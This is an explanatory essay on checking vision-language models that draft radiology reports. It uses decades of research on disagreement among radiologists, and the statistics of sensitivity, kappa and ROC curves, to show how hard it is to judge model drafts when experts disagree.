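# Overseeing AI that reads images: what disagreement among radiologists teaches

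## What image readers do and what checking a vision-language model involves

Radiologists use images of the inside of the body, such as X-ray films, CT scans and mammograms, to find and follow disease. They write reports that other doctors rely on when deciding what to do for a patient. AI developers now build vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, to draft such reports. Somebody has to check the drafts, and experts do not always agree on what an image shows, which makes it harder to check the drafts against their readings. Radiologists have measured their own disagreements since the 1940s and have tried remedies ranging from second readers to computer assistance.

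### One chest film, three readings

*Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023) includes a case that shows most of the difficulty of checking a model that reads images. A patient had a chest X-ray taken lying down, with a portable machine. The reporting radiologist described "marked cardiomegaly", a much enlarged heart. From the same film, the researchers' model, Flamingo-CXR, drafted a report describing the heart as "top normal", the upper end of the normal range. A second radiologist, one of sixteen the team had recruited in India, then reviewed the reporting radiologist's text without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. This radiologist objected that the heart's shadow looked large because of position and technique, and that this was "not true cardiomegaly".

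The checking radiologist was correcting a colleague's report, not judging the model's draft, but the two radiologists' opinions imply opposite verdicts on that draft. The model missed a much enlarged heart if the reporting radiologist was right, but got the heart roughly right if the checking radiologist was.

Both opinions are reasonable. With a portable machine, the X-rays usually enter from the front and the detector lies behind the patient's back. The heart sits toward the front of the chest, so its shadow spreads before it reaches the detector and looks bigger than it would on a standard film. But the reporting radiologist described the enlargement as "stable", which suggests a comparison with an older film. Tanno and colleagues note that the original radiologists had earlier scans and the patient's history. The model had only the one film, and the checking radiologists had a single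 frontal film and the report. The two opinions may therefore differ partly because they were based on different evidence. Tanno and colleagues credited the model with the correct description. They may well be right, but theirs is one more opinion, because the checking exercise didn't separately measure the heart.

A reader is a person or system that interprets an image and gives an answer or a report. A finding is one thing a reader reports as present or absent, such as an enlarged heart. A discrepancy is a difference between two readings of the same image, whether or not anyone knows which is wrong. In *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, Brady (2016) prefers "discrepancy" to "error" for many such cases, because "error" implies the correct answer is beyond dispute. Brady treats a radiology report as an opinion a doctor reaches by weighing evidence, and regards many supposed errors as reasonable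 differences between conscientious practitioners.

Showing that a discrepancy is an error requires a reference standard, the answer against which a reading is scored. It may be a biopsy result, later follow-up or a panel's verdict. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used CT, which builds cross-sectional pictures from many X-ray measurements. They chose emergency patients who had a chest film and a CT scan on the same day, and counted a heart as enlarged if it took up more than half the width of the chest on CT. A same-day CT scan would have measured the disputed heart. Without one, it remains a contested case, in which qualified readers disagree and no independent test has settled the answer.

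Even a good reference standard involves choices, such as the cutoff of one half. CT also shows some things that are barely visible on an ordinary film, so Lim and colleagues caution that judging a reader of films against CT can make the reader look worse than is fair.

### The steps of a reading

A reading can be split into search, recognition, decision and wording. The reader has to look at the right part of the image, notice that something there is unusual, decide what it is and whether it matters, and then report it in words the referring doctor will understand as intended.

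The disagreement about the heart is a problem of decision, because nobody overlooked its large shadow and the dispute is over what it means. In the same film, the reporting radiologist could not make out part of the outline of the left diaphragm, thought the angle might be the cause, and advised repeat films from the back and the side once the patient was better. The model's draft did not mention the lower left lung and concluded that there was no acute disease. If a human reader had left it out, the eyes might never have gone there (search), they might have gone there without anything registering (recognition), or the reader might have seen the blurred outline and dismissed it (decision). The finished text would be the same in all three cases.

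Brady's review sorts radiologists' failures along similar lines. In a perceptual error, which can be a failure of search or recognition, the radiologist doesn't notice an abnormality that is visible in retrospect. In a cognitive error, the radiologist notices the abnormality but misjudges what it means. Communication can also fail, so that the radiologist reads the image correctly but the referring doctor still gets the wrong message.

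Differences in wording can cause trouble even when nobody has made a mistake. For another film in Tanno and colleagues' collection, the model's draft ruled out a *large* pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), while the radiologist had written that a *small* one "cannot be excluded". Both statements can be true, but one might well lead a doctor to order another test when the other would not.

A VLM may not go through anything like these steps internally. They are still a decent checklist for its output, because they help distinguish a draft that omits a finding from one that includes it with the wrong interpretation.

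### Scoring a reader on 1,000 cases

Suppose a reader judges whether each of 1,000 chest films shows a pleural effusion, with CT as the reference standard. The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Effusion on CT | No effusion on CT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader answers "effusion" | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Reader answers "no effusion" | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

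Prevalence is the share of cases in which the finding is present, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that the reader calls abnormal, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of normal cases that the reader calls normal, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Both are calculated down the columns of the table, but a doctor who has just received a report needs to read along a row. Of the 170 films on which the reader answered "effusion", 80 had one, so the positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are right, is 47%. The negative predictive value, the share of negative calls that are right, is 810 of 830, or about 98%.

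It may seem odd that a reader with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is wrong in more than half of its positive calls. This happens because normal films outnumber abnormal ones nine to one, so a small rate of false alarms among them produces many false alarms. In general,

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

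If the same reader moves to a clinic where only 1% of patients have an effusion, the 1,000 films yield 8 correct positive calls and 99 false ones, and the positive predictive value drops to about 7%. On a ward where 40% have one, it rises to 84%. (This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. In practice they can shift too, since sicker patients tend to have more obvious disease.)

The percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of a reader's skill. The reader in the table is right on 890 films, but one that answered "no effusion" every time, without looking, would be right on 900.

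The table also gives an idea of how much work checking takes. An overseer who reviews only the positive calls looks at 170 films and catches all 90 false alarms, but does not see the 20 missed effusions. Those are among the 830 negative calls, about one in 41.

Two readers can also have identical tables and still disagree about individual films. They never disagree if their mistakes fall on the same films, but if their mistakes never overlap, they disagree on 220 of the 1,000 films, 40 with an effusion and 180 without. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases, which is one reason researchers also report kappa, a measure of agreement beyond what chance would produce.

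### What a VLM takes in and gives out

The table fits an older kind of medical AI very well. A classifier takes an image and returns one score for one finding, say 0.7 for pleural effusion. Someone picks a threshold, and scores above it count as positive. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. Later products cover more findings and mark where they are. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes one that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in September 2026. It detects suspected abnormalities on chest films and shows their location. When a tool works from a fixed list of findings, its developer still decides in advance which questions it will answer.

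A VLM has a component that converts the image into lists of numbers and a language model that generates text from those numbers and any text that came with the image. The language model produces the report piece by piece, and each piece depends on the image and the words so far. The input can include much more than one picture. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at Northwestern Medicine, a hospital system based in Chicago, that receives the current films and one earlier study side by side in a single square image. It also receives a short text giving the type of examination, the reason for it, the time since the earlier study and the name of the radiologist who will sign the report. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that also takes questions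 and can return a free-text report, a report in a prescribed template or a direct answer.

Companies want to bring such drafting into ordinary care. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, reports that Aidoc is working on preliminary chest X-ray reports for more than 100 findings. Harrison.ai announced a similar FDA status for its own drafting software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation speeds up a device's review but does not allow the company to sell it. In the announcement, Harrison.ai describes its software as investigational.

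Free text is harder to score than a number. Filling in a table like the one above requires turning each report into a list of findings, present or absent, and deciding what to do when a report does not mention an effusion. Lim and colleagues used a separate language model for this. Free text also has no threshold to adjust, so Tanno and colleagues needed another way to plot the trade-off between their model's sensitivity and specificity. They had it generate 250 candidate reports for each image, extracted the findings from each report and combined them into a probability.

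Text can also contain information that did not come from the image. Lim and colleagues define a hallucination as information that nobody could derive from the single frontal film the model received, such as a remark about a lateral (side) view or an earlier examination. One draft that Tanno and colleagues printed begins by describing frontal and lateral radiographs, though the model had only a frontal one.

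Extra information poses a subtler problem when it is real. Mall and colleagues gave several models a film of a patient whose cancer had spread through both lungs. From the image alone, the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.7 reported probable viral pneumonia. When the researchers added a line of history saying that the patient was on chemotherapy for a tumor of placental tissue, it reported metastases instead. A radiologist would also use that history, and should. But a correct sentence in a draft may depend heavily on the request form, so checking only whether the sentence is correct won't show how well the model reads films.

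### What an overseer can do

At Northwestern, a server receives the images and clinical data as soon as the examination ends, and the draft is ready within seconds. The radiologist can load it into the usual reporting software through a template, then verify and edit it. Huang and colleagues compare this to a senior doctor checking a trainee's report.

The simplest response to a draft is to sign it unchanged. The next simplest is to correct it. In the study by Tanno and colleagues, radiologists marked each passage they disagreed with and gave the reason as a wrong finding, location or severity. They also noted whether the mistake could harm the patient or affect treatment, and wrote a replacement. One draft said that a patient's pacemaker had two leads, and the radiologist changed this to one. This procedure is sensible, but it starts from a passage in the text, so a finding that the draft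 omits altogether, like the blurred diaphragm, leaves the radiologist nothing to mark. The overseer therefore has to read the image as well as the draft. So do automated judges (models that grade another model's output), because, as *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) points out, some errors leave no trace in the text.

Lim and colleagues had radiologists grade reports on a four-point scale from acceptable as is, through minor and major revision, to not acceptable. The bottom grade was for reports that got wrong an abnormality serious enough to need referral. The top grade corresponds to accepting a draft, the middle two to correcting it, and the bottom to rejecting it. The choice between major revision and rejection depends partly on how long the corrections would take, because past some point it is easier to write a new report.

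The scale has no grade for "I can't tell". An overseer who can't tell can escalate by asking another reader or ordering another test. The reporting radiologist in the opening case did this for the lower left lung by recommending repeat films. An ultrasound scan would probably have settled the question about the heart. Escalation takes money and a colleague's time, so an overseer can't escalate every doubt.

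All of these responses deal with one image. An overseer with authority over the system can also withdraw the model, either entirely or for a particular finding or type of examination. One bad draft will rarely justify that, so the decision depends on records. The Northwestern system logs every draft, whether the radiologist used it, the final report and the time taken. The radiologist's edits are evidence about the model, but they are ambiguous. A radiologist may leave a draft unchanged because it was right or because they didn't look carefully.

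### Why radiology's record is useful

Radiologists work from stored images, and Brady notes that almost everything they do is open to reinterpretation long afterward. Researchers can give the same film to another reader, to the same reader months later, or to a model built after the patient's hospital stay. Most professional judgments leave little that anyone can check, as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest and can't give the sound to a colleague ten years later.

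Sometimes the correct diagnosis becomes clear later, because a surgeon removes the lump and a pathologist examines it, or because a cancer grows until it is obvious. Brady cautions that whether a radiologist made an error is more often decided by expert opinion than by such proof. A reviewer who knows the outcome also tends to believe it was foreseeable, so rereading an old film with the diagnosis in hand is a different test from reading it without that knowledge.

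Radiologists have also published work on their mistakes for more than seventy years. Brady finds less of this literature in most other specialties and attributes the difference to radiology's archived images, which make past decisions easier to revisit. This literature is a long record of people checking other people's readings of images, often without a certain answer to check against.

Overseers of VLMs are now in much the same position. How should they check a model's account of an image when qualified people disagree about what the image shows? Which remedies that radiologists have tried on their own readings are likely to work on a model's readings?

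## How often radiologists disagree and how disagreement is measured

### The tuberculosis films

In the mid-1940s the US Veterans Administration wanted to know which type of chest X-ray worked best for finding tuberculosis in large numbers of people. A team of radiologists, lung specialists and a biostatistician used five readers to compare several types, from cheap miniature films to the full-size celluloid films that hospitals used, and published the result in 1947. No type of film did better than the others, but the readers contradicted one another and themselves strikingly often, as Lysen recounts in *Errors and fallibility in radiology*.

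L. Henry Garland, a radiologist in San Francisco, published a follow-up in 1949 and kept studying the subject for another decade. By Garland's count, experienced readers missed about 30% of the chest films that showed disease and disagreed with their own earlier readings about 20% of the time. They also "overread" about 2% of the negative films, reporting disease that wasn't there.

The 30% figure is now quoted in two ways. Garland's 1959 paper gives it as the share of positive films that readers missed, while Lysen gives it as the share of cases on which readers disagreed. These are very different quantities. Suppose that 10% of films are positive, and that two readers each independently miss 30% of the positive films and wrongly call 2% of the negative ones positive. They will disagree on only about 8% of all films, because most films are negative and both readers get nearly all of those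 right. Garland's version is safer to quote because his worked example counts missed positives.

The editors of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* called the 1947 findings astonishing and admitted that people had tended to treat radiology as an exact science. A well-known professor of radiology told his friend Garland that he hoped the investigations would stop because they were so bad for morale. Other radiologists accepted the numbers but said that they themselves would do better in their everyday work. Researchers in Denmark and the Netherlands soon repeated the studies, and many of the reports that followed found similar percentages. Lysen describes very experienced radiologists who read the same survey films more than once and still varied just as much. In south Wales, readers could not agree on which coal miners' films showed black lung disease that qualified for compensation.

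Garland did not think radiologists were unusually bad. He collected studies in which eight experienced internists agreed only 15% of the time on the simplest signs of emphysema, and five pediatricians agreed only 7% of the time on which children were malnourished.

### Later studies of CT, mammography and lung screening

Better machines have not brought the rates down much. In 2010 Hani Abujudeh and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital had three experienced abdominal radiologists reread CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis without seeing the original reports. The rereading radiologist had originally reported 30 of the 60 scans, and a colleague had reported the other 30. Brady gives major discrepancy rates of 26% with colleagues' reports and 32% with the radiologists' own. Bruno (2017), in *256 Shades of gray*, roughly reverses them, giving over 30% disagreement between radiologists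 and over 25% with their own readings. Brady's order matches other summaries of the study and is probably right, but the order matters little because, with so few scans, a gap of six percentage points could easily be chance. Surprisingly, radiologists were about as likely to disagree with their own earlier report as with a colleague's.

Bruno, like Brady, does not take disagreement on this scale as proof of error. This seems right, but if two reports contradict each other about whether a tumor has spread, at least one is wrong about the patient, even though the radiologist who wrote it may have read the scan competently.

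The best-known study of mammography came from Joann Elmore and colleagues at Yale in 1994. They gave ten radiologists the same 150 mammograms, 27 from women with confirmed breast cancer and 123 from women who showed no sign of it over three years of follow-up. The radiologists read the set twice, five months apart. A thesis from the same project, Howard's *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management* (1994), reports that one radiologist called 16% of the mammograms normal and another 61%, that biopsy recommendations ranged from 9% to 31% of patients, and that sensitivity ranged from 37% to 85%, or from 10 to 23 of the 27 cancers. Unlike the readers in the Massachusetts study, the radiologists were more consistent with themselves across the two readings than with each other.

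Howard also found that for 19% of the patients, at least one reader called the mammogram normal while another called it suspicious for cancer. The figure is so high partly because there were ten readers. Ten readers make 45 pairs, and a patient counts if even one pair disagrees this way. Even if the readers had split five against five on every one of those patients, only 25 of the 45 pairs would have disagreed each time. The average pair therefore disagreed this way on at most about 11% of all patients, and probably on far fewer.

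Kopans (1994), in *The Accuracy of Mammographic Interpretation*, an editorial published alongside Elmore's paper, was not surprised by the variation and argued that the trial's design had amplified it. Nearly one in five of the women in the trial had cancer, compared with well under one in a hundred at an ordinary screening clinic. But Elmore also found variation in everyday practice. *Community radiologists vary widely in how they interpret the same screening mammograms*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a later study by Elmore of 24 community radiologists and 8,734 screening mammograms, in which the younger, more recently trained radiologists had two to four times as many false positives as the older ones.

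Lung cancer screening with low-dose CT shows the same pattern. In the National Lung Screening Trial, the American trial that showed such screening reduces deaths, radiologists' false-positive rates ranged from 4% to 69%, according to Health Imaging's *NLST false-positive rate ranged from 4 to 69 percent*. Radiologists now classify screening scans with Lung-RADS, a scale meant to standardize follow-up after a nodule is found. Kim, You and colleagues (2026) note in *Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary Hospitals* that readers still vary significantly in how they use it. *Nodule Characteristics, Clinical Risk Factors, and Radiologist Experience*, a 2025 study of 16 radiologists at three sites, found that those with less than ten years' experience were more likely to call a first scan positive, much as in Elmore's community study.

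The largest recent study appeared in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* in 2026. RT Medical's *Same images, different reports* describes it as covering 1,400 radiologists and roughly 200,000 lung-screening scans, with false-positive rates from 11% to 22%. For two of the radiologists picked at random, one was on average twice as likely as the other to flag something that later proved harmless.

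RT Medical's title is misleading because each radiologist read a different set of images. Some of the spread therefore comes from differences in patients, scanners and the availability of older scans for comparison, and chance adds to it. The radiologists averaged about 140 scans each. At that number, readers who all had a true false-positive rate of 16% would show observed rates mostly between 10% and 22%. A few dozen of the 1,400 radiologists would fall outside that range, so the published 11% to 22% is presumably a middle range or a statistically smoothed one. Designs like Elmore's avoid this problem by having everyone read the same cases, but the setting is artificial.

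### Why 4% and 30% can both be right

Brady cites an error rate of 3–5% in daily work and an average of about 30% in retrospective studies. Garland had already explained most of the difference in 1959 with an example of 100 films, 10 of them positive. If a reader misses three of the positive films and calls two of the negative ones positive, that is five mistakes in 100 films, or 5%. But the films were taken to find people with disease, and the reader missed three in ten of them, or 30%.

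(Garland then added the 2% of negative films overread to the 30% of positive films missed and called the sum a combined error rate of about 32%. The two percentages have different denominators, so their sum isn't the rate of anything.)

Garland measured readers missing about 30% of positive films and overreading about 2% of negative ones. At those rates, a reader of 1,000 films, 100 of them positive, makes 30 + 18 = 48 mistakes, or 4.8%. Rates found in ordinary practice are close to this. University of Texas researchers found a mean error rate of 4.4% at six community hospitals. In early testing of RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's scale for scoring disagreement with a colleague's earlier report, the disagreement rate was 3% to 3.5% across more than 20,000 examinations.

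The match is a little closer than it should be, though, because the everyday figures count only the mistakes that somebody noticed. If two radiologists each miss 30% of positive films, independently of each other, then of 100 positive films the first will miss 30 and the second will catch only 21 of those. The second will probably catch fewer than that, because hard cases are hard for both. A reviewer who can see the first report may also be inclined to agree with it. Everyday rates are therefore best treated as lower bounds.

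The mix of cases in a study also affects the figure it reports, as the denominator does. Many of the high figures come from studies that reviewed earlier images of patients known to have cancer. In one such study of lung screening, 90% of the cancers were visible in retrospect on earlier films. What reviewers find in retrospect also depends on what they know. Brady cites a 1993 study of earlier mammograms from women who turned out to have breast cancer. Reviewers found signs of it in 41% when they read blind and in 75% when they knew where the cancer had later appeared. A researcher could honestly report either number as the share of cancers that the original radiologists missed.

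The measured rate also depends on what counts as a discrepancy. When specialist neuroradiologists reread CT and MRI scans that general radiologists had reported, they found major discrepancies in 13% and minor ones in 21%, so the rate is 34% if both count and 13% if only major ones do. "Major" can mean either that the two readings are far apart or that the difference would change treatment. In a study of cancer CT in Brady's review, readers disagreed on 31–37% of the scans, but the disagreement changed the staging in 19%.

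The disagreement rate between two readers also differs from the error rate of one. For emergency X-rays, Brady reports major disagreements between two observers on 5–9% of films and an estimated error rate of 3–6% per observer. This is about what one would expect, since two observers disagree when either one errs, unless they make the same mistake.

Bruno estimates that a typical American radiologist, who reads 18,000 examinations a year with a 4% error rate, makes about 700 errors annually. Using a national estimate of 12 million diagnostic errors a year and radiology's share of harm reports in Pennsylvania, Bruno gets about 19 per radiologist. Both estimates are crude, but a gap of that size suggests that most errors either go unnoticed or do no harm.

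### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of images on which two readers give the same answer. This percentage can be high even when neither reader is any good. If a finding is rare and both readers nearly always answer "no", they will nearly always agree, even if they never look at the images.

Kappa corrects for this. Its formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

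where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement one would expect if each reader kept the same overall rate of positive answers but distributed them at random. If the first reader calls a share $a$ of the images positive and the second a share $b$, then $p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. The numerator is how far the readers got beyond chance, and the denominator is how far they could have got.

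Here are two invented sets of 1,000 images. The readers agree on 960 images in each set.

| | Rare finding | Common finding |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers positive | 30 | 480 |
| Only the first positive | 20 | 20 |
| Only the second positive | 20 | 20 |
| Both readers negative | 930 | 480 |
| Observed agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.92 |

For the rare finding, each reader calls 50 of 1,000 images positive, so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.58. For the common finding, each reader calls half the images positive, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.96 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.92.

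The first pair's lower kappa reflects a difference that matters to patients, not only the rarity of the finding. When the first reader reports the rare finding, the second agrees in 30 of 50 cases (60%). For the common finding, the second agrees in 480 of 500 (96%). A patient with a positive report therefore has much more reason to want another opinion for the rare finding than for the common one.

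The objection does matter when people compare kappas from different places. Suppose two readers each have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity and make independent mistakes. If half the patients have the finding, their kappa is 0.49. The same readers' kappa falls to 0.31 at a prevalence of 10% and to 0.05 at 1%, although their raw agreement rises slightly, from 75% to 82%. A kappa from a specialist hospital is therefore a poor guide to what to expect from the same readers in a screening program, and anyone who publishes a kappa should publish the underlying table with it.

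Many readings have more than two possible results. Elmore's radiologists chose among four categories: normal, probably benign, indeterminate and suspicious for cancer. Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements equally, whether "normal" is paired with "probably benign" or with "suspicious for cancer". Weighted kappa gives partial credit when readers choose different but close categories. With linear weights on a four-step scale, readers get full credit for choosing the same category, two-thirds for neighboring categories, one-third for categories two steps apart and none for categories at opposite ends. The formula stays the same, except that $p_o$ and $p_e$ are now average credit rather than simple agreement.

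Credit can also fall with the square of the distance between two readings, in which case readings in neighboring categories get eight-ninths of full credit. Researchers who use different weights can get quite different kappas from the same readings, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret without knowing the weights.

In Elmore's study, the median weighted agreement between pairs of radiologists was 78% and the median weighted kappa was 0.47. Together these imply that chance alone would have produced about 58% weighted agreement, though this is approximate because the two medians may come from different pairs. The radiologists' agreement was a little under halfway between chance and perfect. Howard calls this moderate, which is the conventional label for a kappa of this size and doesn't depend on what the disagreements would have meant for the women concerned.

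### What kappa leaves out

Kappa is computed without a reference standard, so it cannot show who is right or whether two readers who agree are making the same mistakes. The reader in the earlier example found 80 of the 100 effusions in 1,000 films and raised 90 false alarms. If a second reader had the same totals, the kappa between them could range from 0.22, if their mistakes never overlapped, to 1, if they missed the same 20 effusions and raised the same false alarms.

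The first reader and a flawless one would agree on 890 films, with a kappa of 0.53. If models were judged by their agreement with the first reader, a perfect model would therefore score 0.53, while one that copied all of the reader's mistakes would score 1. This is a serious problem for anyone who evaluates a VLM against radiologists' reports, particularly if the developer trained it on similar reports. High agreement may mean that the model is accurate, or only that it has learned the radiologists' habits, including the bad ones.

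Low agreement is somewhat more informative about accuracy than high agreement, because two readers can agree and both be wrong. If they give opposite answers about whether an effusion is present, one of them must be wrong. Two readers who disagree on 22% of films therefore have an average error rate of at least 11%.

### Seeing differently or reporting at a different threshold

Two radiologists can notice the same faint shadow and be equally suspicious of it, yet write different reports, because one reports anything doubtful and the other waits for stronger evidence. Early researchers partly recognized this when they described "optimistic" and "pessimistic" readers. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists had developed for problems like picking out aircraft on a radar screen, provided a better tool. Lee Lusted, a radiologist who had worked on radar during the war, was a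 volunteer reader in one of the early-1950s studies of observer error and later helped bring the theory into medicine. According to Lysen, radiology researchers began using its main graph, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, in the late 1960s.

To draw an ROC curve, researchers ask a reader to rate how suspicious each image looks instead of answering yes or no. Any rating can then serve as the threshold for a positive call, as with a classifier's score. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) at each threshold.

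Here are three points on one such curve for a reader of 1,000 films, 100 of which show an effusion. The figures hold if the reader's levels of suspicion form a bell curve for normal films and a second one, equally wide but centered higher, for abnormal films.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 80% | 270 |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 170 |
| High | 60% | 97% | 87 |

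If the first two rows belonged to two radiologists who had exactly the same suspicion about every film, they would still disagree on 100 of the 1,000 films, and their kappa would be 0.71. To agree more often, they would have to agree on how much suspicion justifies a report. Looking harder wouldn't help, because neither sees anything that the other doesn't.

Readers who differ in what they can see lie on different curves. The usual summary of a curve is the area under it, which is the probability that the reader is more suspicious of a randomly chosen abnormal image than of a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The area for the reader in the table is about 0.93, whichever threshold the reader uses.

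In *Variability in the interpretation of screening mammograms by US radiologists*, Beam, Layde and Sullivan (1996) had 108 radiologists from a sample of 50 accredited US mammography centers read the same 79 mammograms blind. The radiologists' sensitivity varied by at least 40 percentage points, and the rate at which they recommended biopsy for women without cancer varied by at least 45. The areas under their ROC curves varied by up to 11 points.

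Differences in threshold clearly mattered a lot among the American radiologists, since they are the easiest way to explain such a wide range of unnecessary biopsies. But the area under the curve is a compressed scale, so a difference of 11 points suggests that the radiologists also differed considerably in how well they could tell abnormal images from normal ones. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, if two readers with areas of 0.93 and 0.82 both raise false alarms on 10% of normal images, the first catches about 79% of the abnormal images and the second about 51%.

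Other evidence points to a mixture. In the 2026 lung-screening study, radiologists with above-median false-positive rates had a sensitivity of 97%, compared with 92% for the rest, as one would expect if they used lower thresholds. Howard likewise found that radiologists with high sensitivity often recommended immediate work-up for women who did not have cancer. But OBG Management (2008) summarizes a study of 123 radiologists and 35,895 diagnostic mammograms (those done because of a symptom or sign) in which sensitivity varied substantially even among radiologists with similar false-positive rates, which thresholds can't explain. Some of that variation will be chance, since the radiologists averaged under 300 mammograms each and most of those would not have shown cancer, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

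Elmore's team also brought the radiologists together after the readings to discuss the cases on which they had disagreed. Their explanations included differences in what they had perceived, how they had characterized it, and their "thresholds of concern". In Howard's results, radiologists disagreed for 42% of the patients about which breast contained the most suspicious abnormality. This fits a difference in perception, since a difference in threshold alone would not make two people point to opposite sides. Many of these disagreements were probably about trivial changes, however, because they became less common as the readings became more suspicious.

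The same distinction applies when a VLM's draft reports disagree with a radiologist's. If the model mentions fewer effusions, it may be missing them, or it may be detecting faint ones and leaving them out. A developer can probably fix the second problem by changing the instructions or the training, but the first requires a model that reads images better. One draft per image isn't enough to tell which problem the model has, because it gives only one point on the ROC curve.

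An ROC curve also doesn't show which threshold to use, because that depends on how bad a missed disease is compared with a false alarm. RT Medical reports that on first screening scans in the 2026 study, the radiologists with below-median false-positive rates avoided about 100 false alarms for each additional cancer they missed. A false alarm in lung screening usually means another scan some months later and a period of worry, and only occasionally a biopsy. Many patients would accept 100 false alarms to catch one more cancer, but a hospital that has to find 100 more scanner appointments might not. Two radiologists who weigh these harms differently will keep disagreeing, however good they both are at spotting disease.

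## Why readers miss abnormalities that are visible

Many of the cancers that radiologists miss are visible when someone looks at the film again. A strict reporting threshold can explain some of these misses, but readers can only apply a threshold to something they have found. Researchers have therefore tracked where readers look and altered images to see what makes the same abnormality harder to find.

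### Where the eyes went

An eye tracker records where a reader's gaze rests and for how long. In some of the earliest eye-tracking work, Kundel and Nodine had radiologists search chest films for lung nodules, small round spots that can be early cancers. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how they sorted the misses into errors of search, recognition and decision. If the gaze never landed on the nodule, they called the miss a search error. If it came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule (about three centimeters on a screen 60 centimeters away) but stayed for less than 600 milliseconds, they called it a recognition error, and if it stayed longer, a decision error. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors.

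On these figures, the radiologists had looked at roughly 70% of the nodules they failed to report. The division between recognition and decision is less reliable than the figure for search, because it rests entirely on the 600-millisecond cutoff. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, point out that some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others, so no single cutoff suits them all. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer* reports an average gaze of 3.1 seconds for missed nodules that readers had looked at. A reader who looks at a shadow for that long may be deciding that it is harmless, or may still be trying to make it out.

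The mix of errors also depends on the kind of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation* reports that decision errors, the most common type when readers look for lung cancer on chest films, made up a fairly small share in a study of lung-screening CT. Researchers traditionally thought the three types were about equally common, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. CT separates structures that overlap on a film, so a nodule is easier to identify once the reader gets to it. But the reader has to find it among many slices, and search strategy matters. "Drillers" keep their eyes on one region while scrolling through the slices, and "scanners" look across a whole slice before moving on. Search errors were twice as common among scanners as among drillers (60% versus 30%).

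### One abnormality hides another

In the 1960s radiologists noticed that colleagues who found one abnormality on a film often missed a second. They supposed that readers were satisfied with the first find and stopped looking, so they called the problem "satisfaction of search". Psychologists have since found it in students searching for letters on a screen, but prefer the name "subsequent search misses" because the older name assumes an explanation. The review by Adamo and colleagues cites an estimate that such misses account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error.

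Ordinary films are a poor test of whether one abnormality makes readers miss another, since a film with two abnormalities may simply be harder to read. In *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990) instead took films with a real, or "native", abnormality and made a second version of each that differed only by a simulated lung nodule elsewhere on the film. They scored only the responses to the native abnormality and found that adding the nodule reduced readers' accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve. The statistical evidence was moderate (p = 0.025 for the average of the individual curves and 0.08 for the pooled one).

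Twenty-five years later, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues repeated the experiment with digital images in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest radiographs, half of which had a native abnormality. They read each radiograph twice, once with an added nodule and once without. This time the nodule did not affect accuracy. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the radiologists found 33% of the native abnormalities either way. But the nodule made them more reluctant to report anything else. When the researchers reanalyzed their film experiments from 1990 and 2000, they found the same reluctance in addition to the loss of accuracy.

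In the table below, a false report means that a reader described an abnormality other than a nodule on a film that had no such abnormality. The strict threshold counts only readers' most confident reports, and the lenient threshold also counts tentative ones. The arrows point from results for films without the added nodule to results for films with it.

| Experiments | Threshold | Native abnormalities reported | False reports |
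|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 and 2000, film | Strict | 44% → 39% | 4% → 5% |
| 1990 and 2000, film | Lenient | 60% → 52% | 33% → 25% |
| 2015, digital | Strict | 23% → 19% | 6% → 3% |
| 2015, digital | Lenient | 47% → 40% | 17% → 12% |

The first row shows the loss of accuracy. With the nodule present, readers made fewer correct confident reports but no fewer false ones. In 2015, correct and false reports fell together at both thresholds, as happens when readers move along one ROC curve to a stricter threshold.

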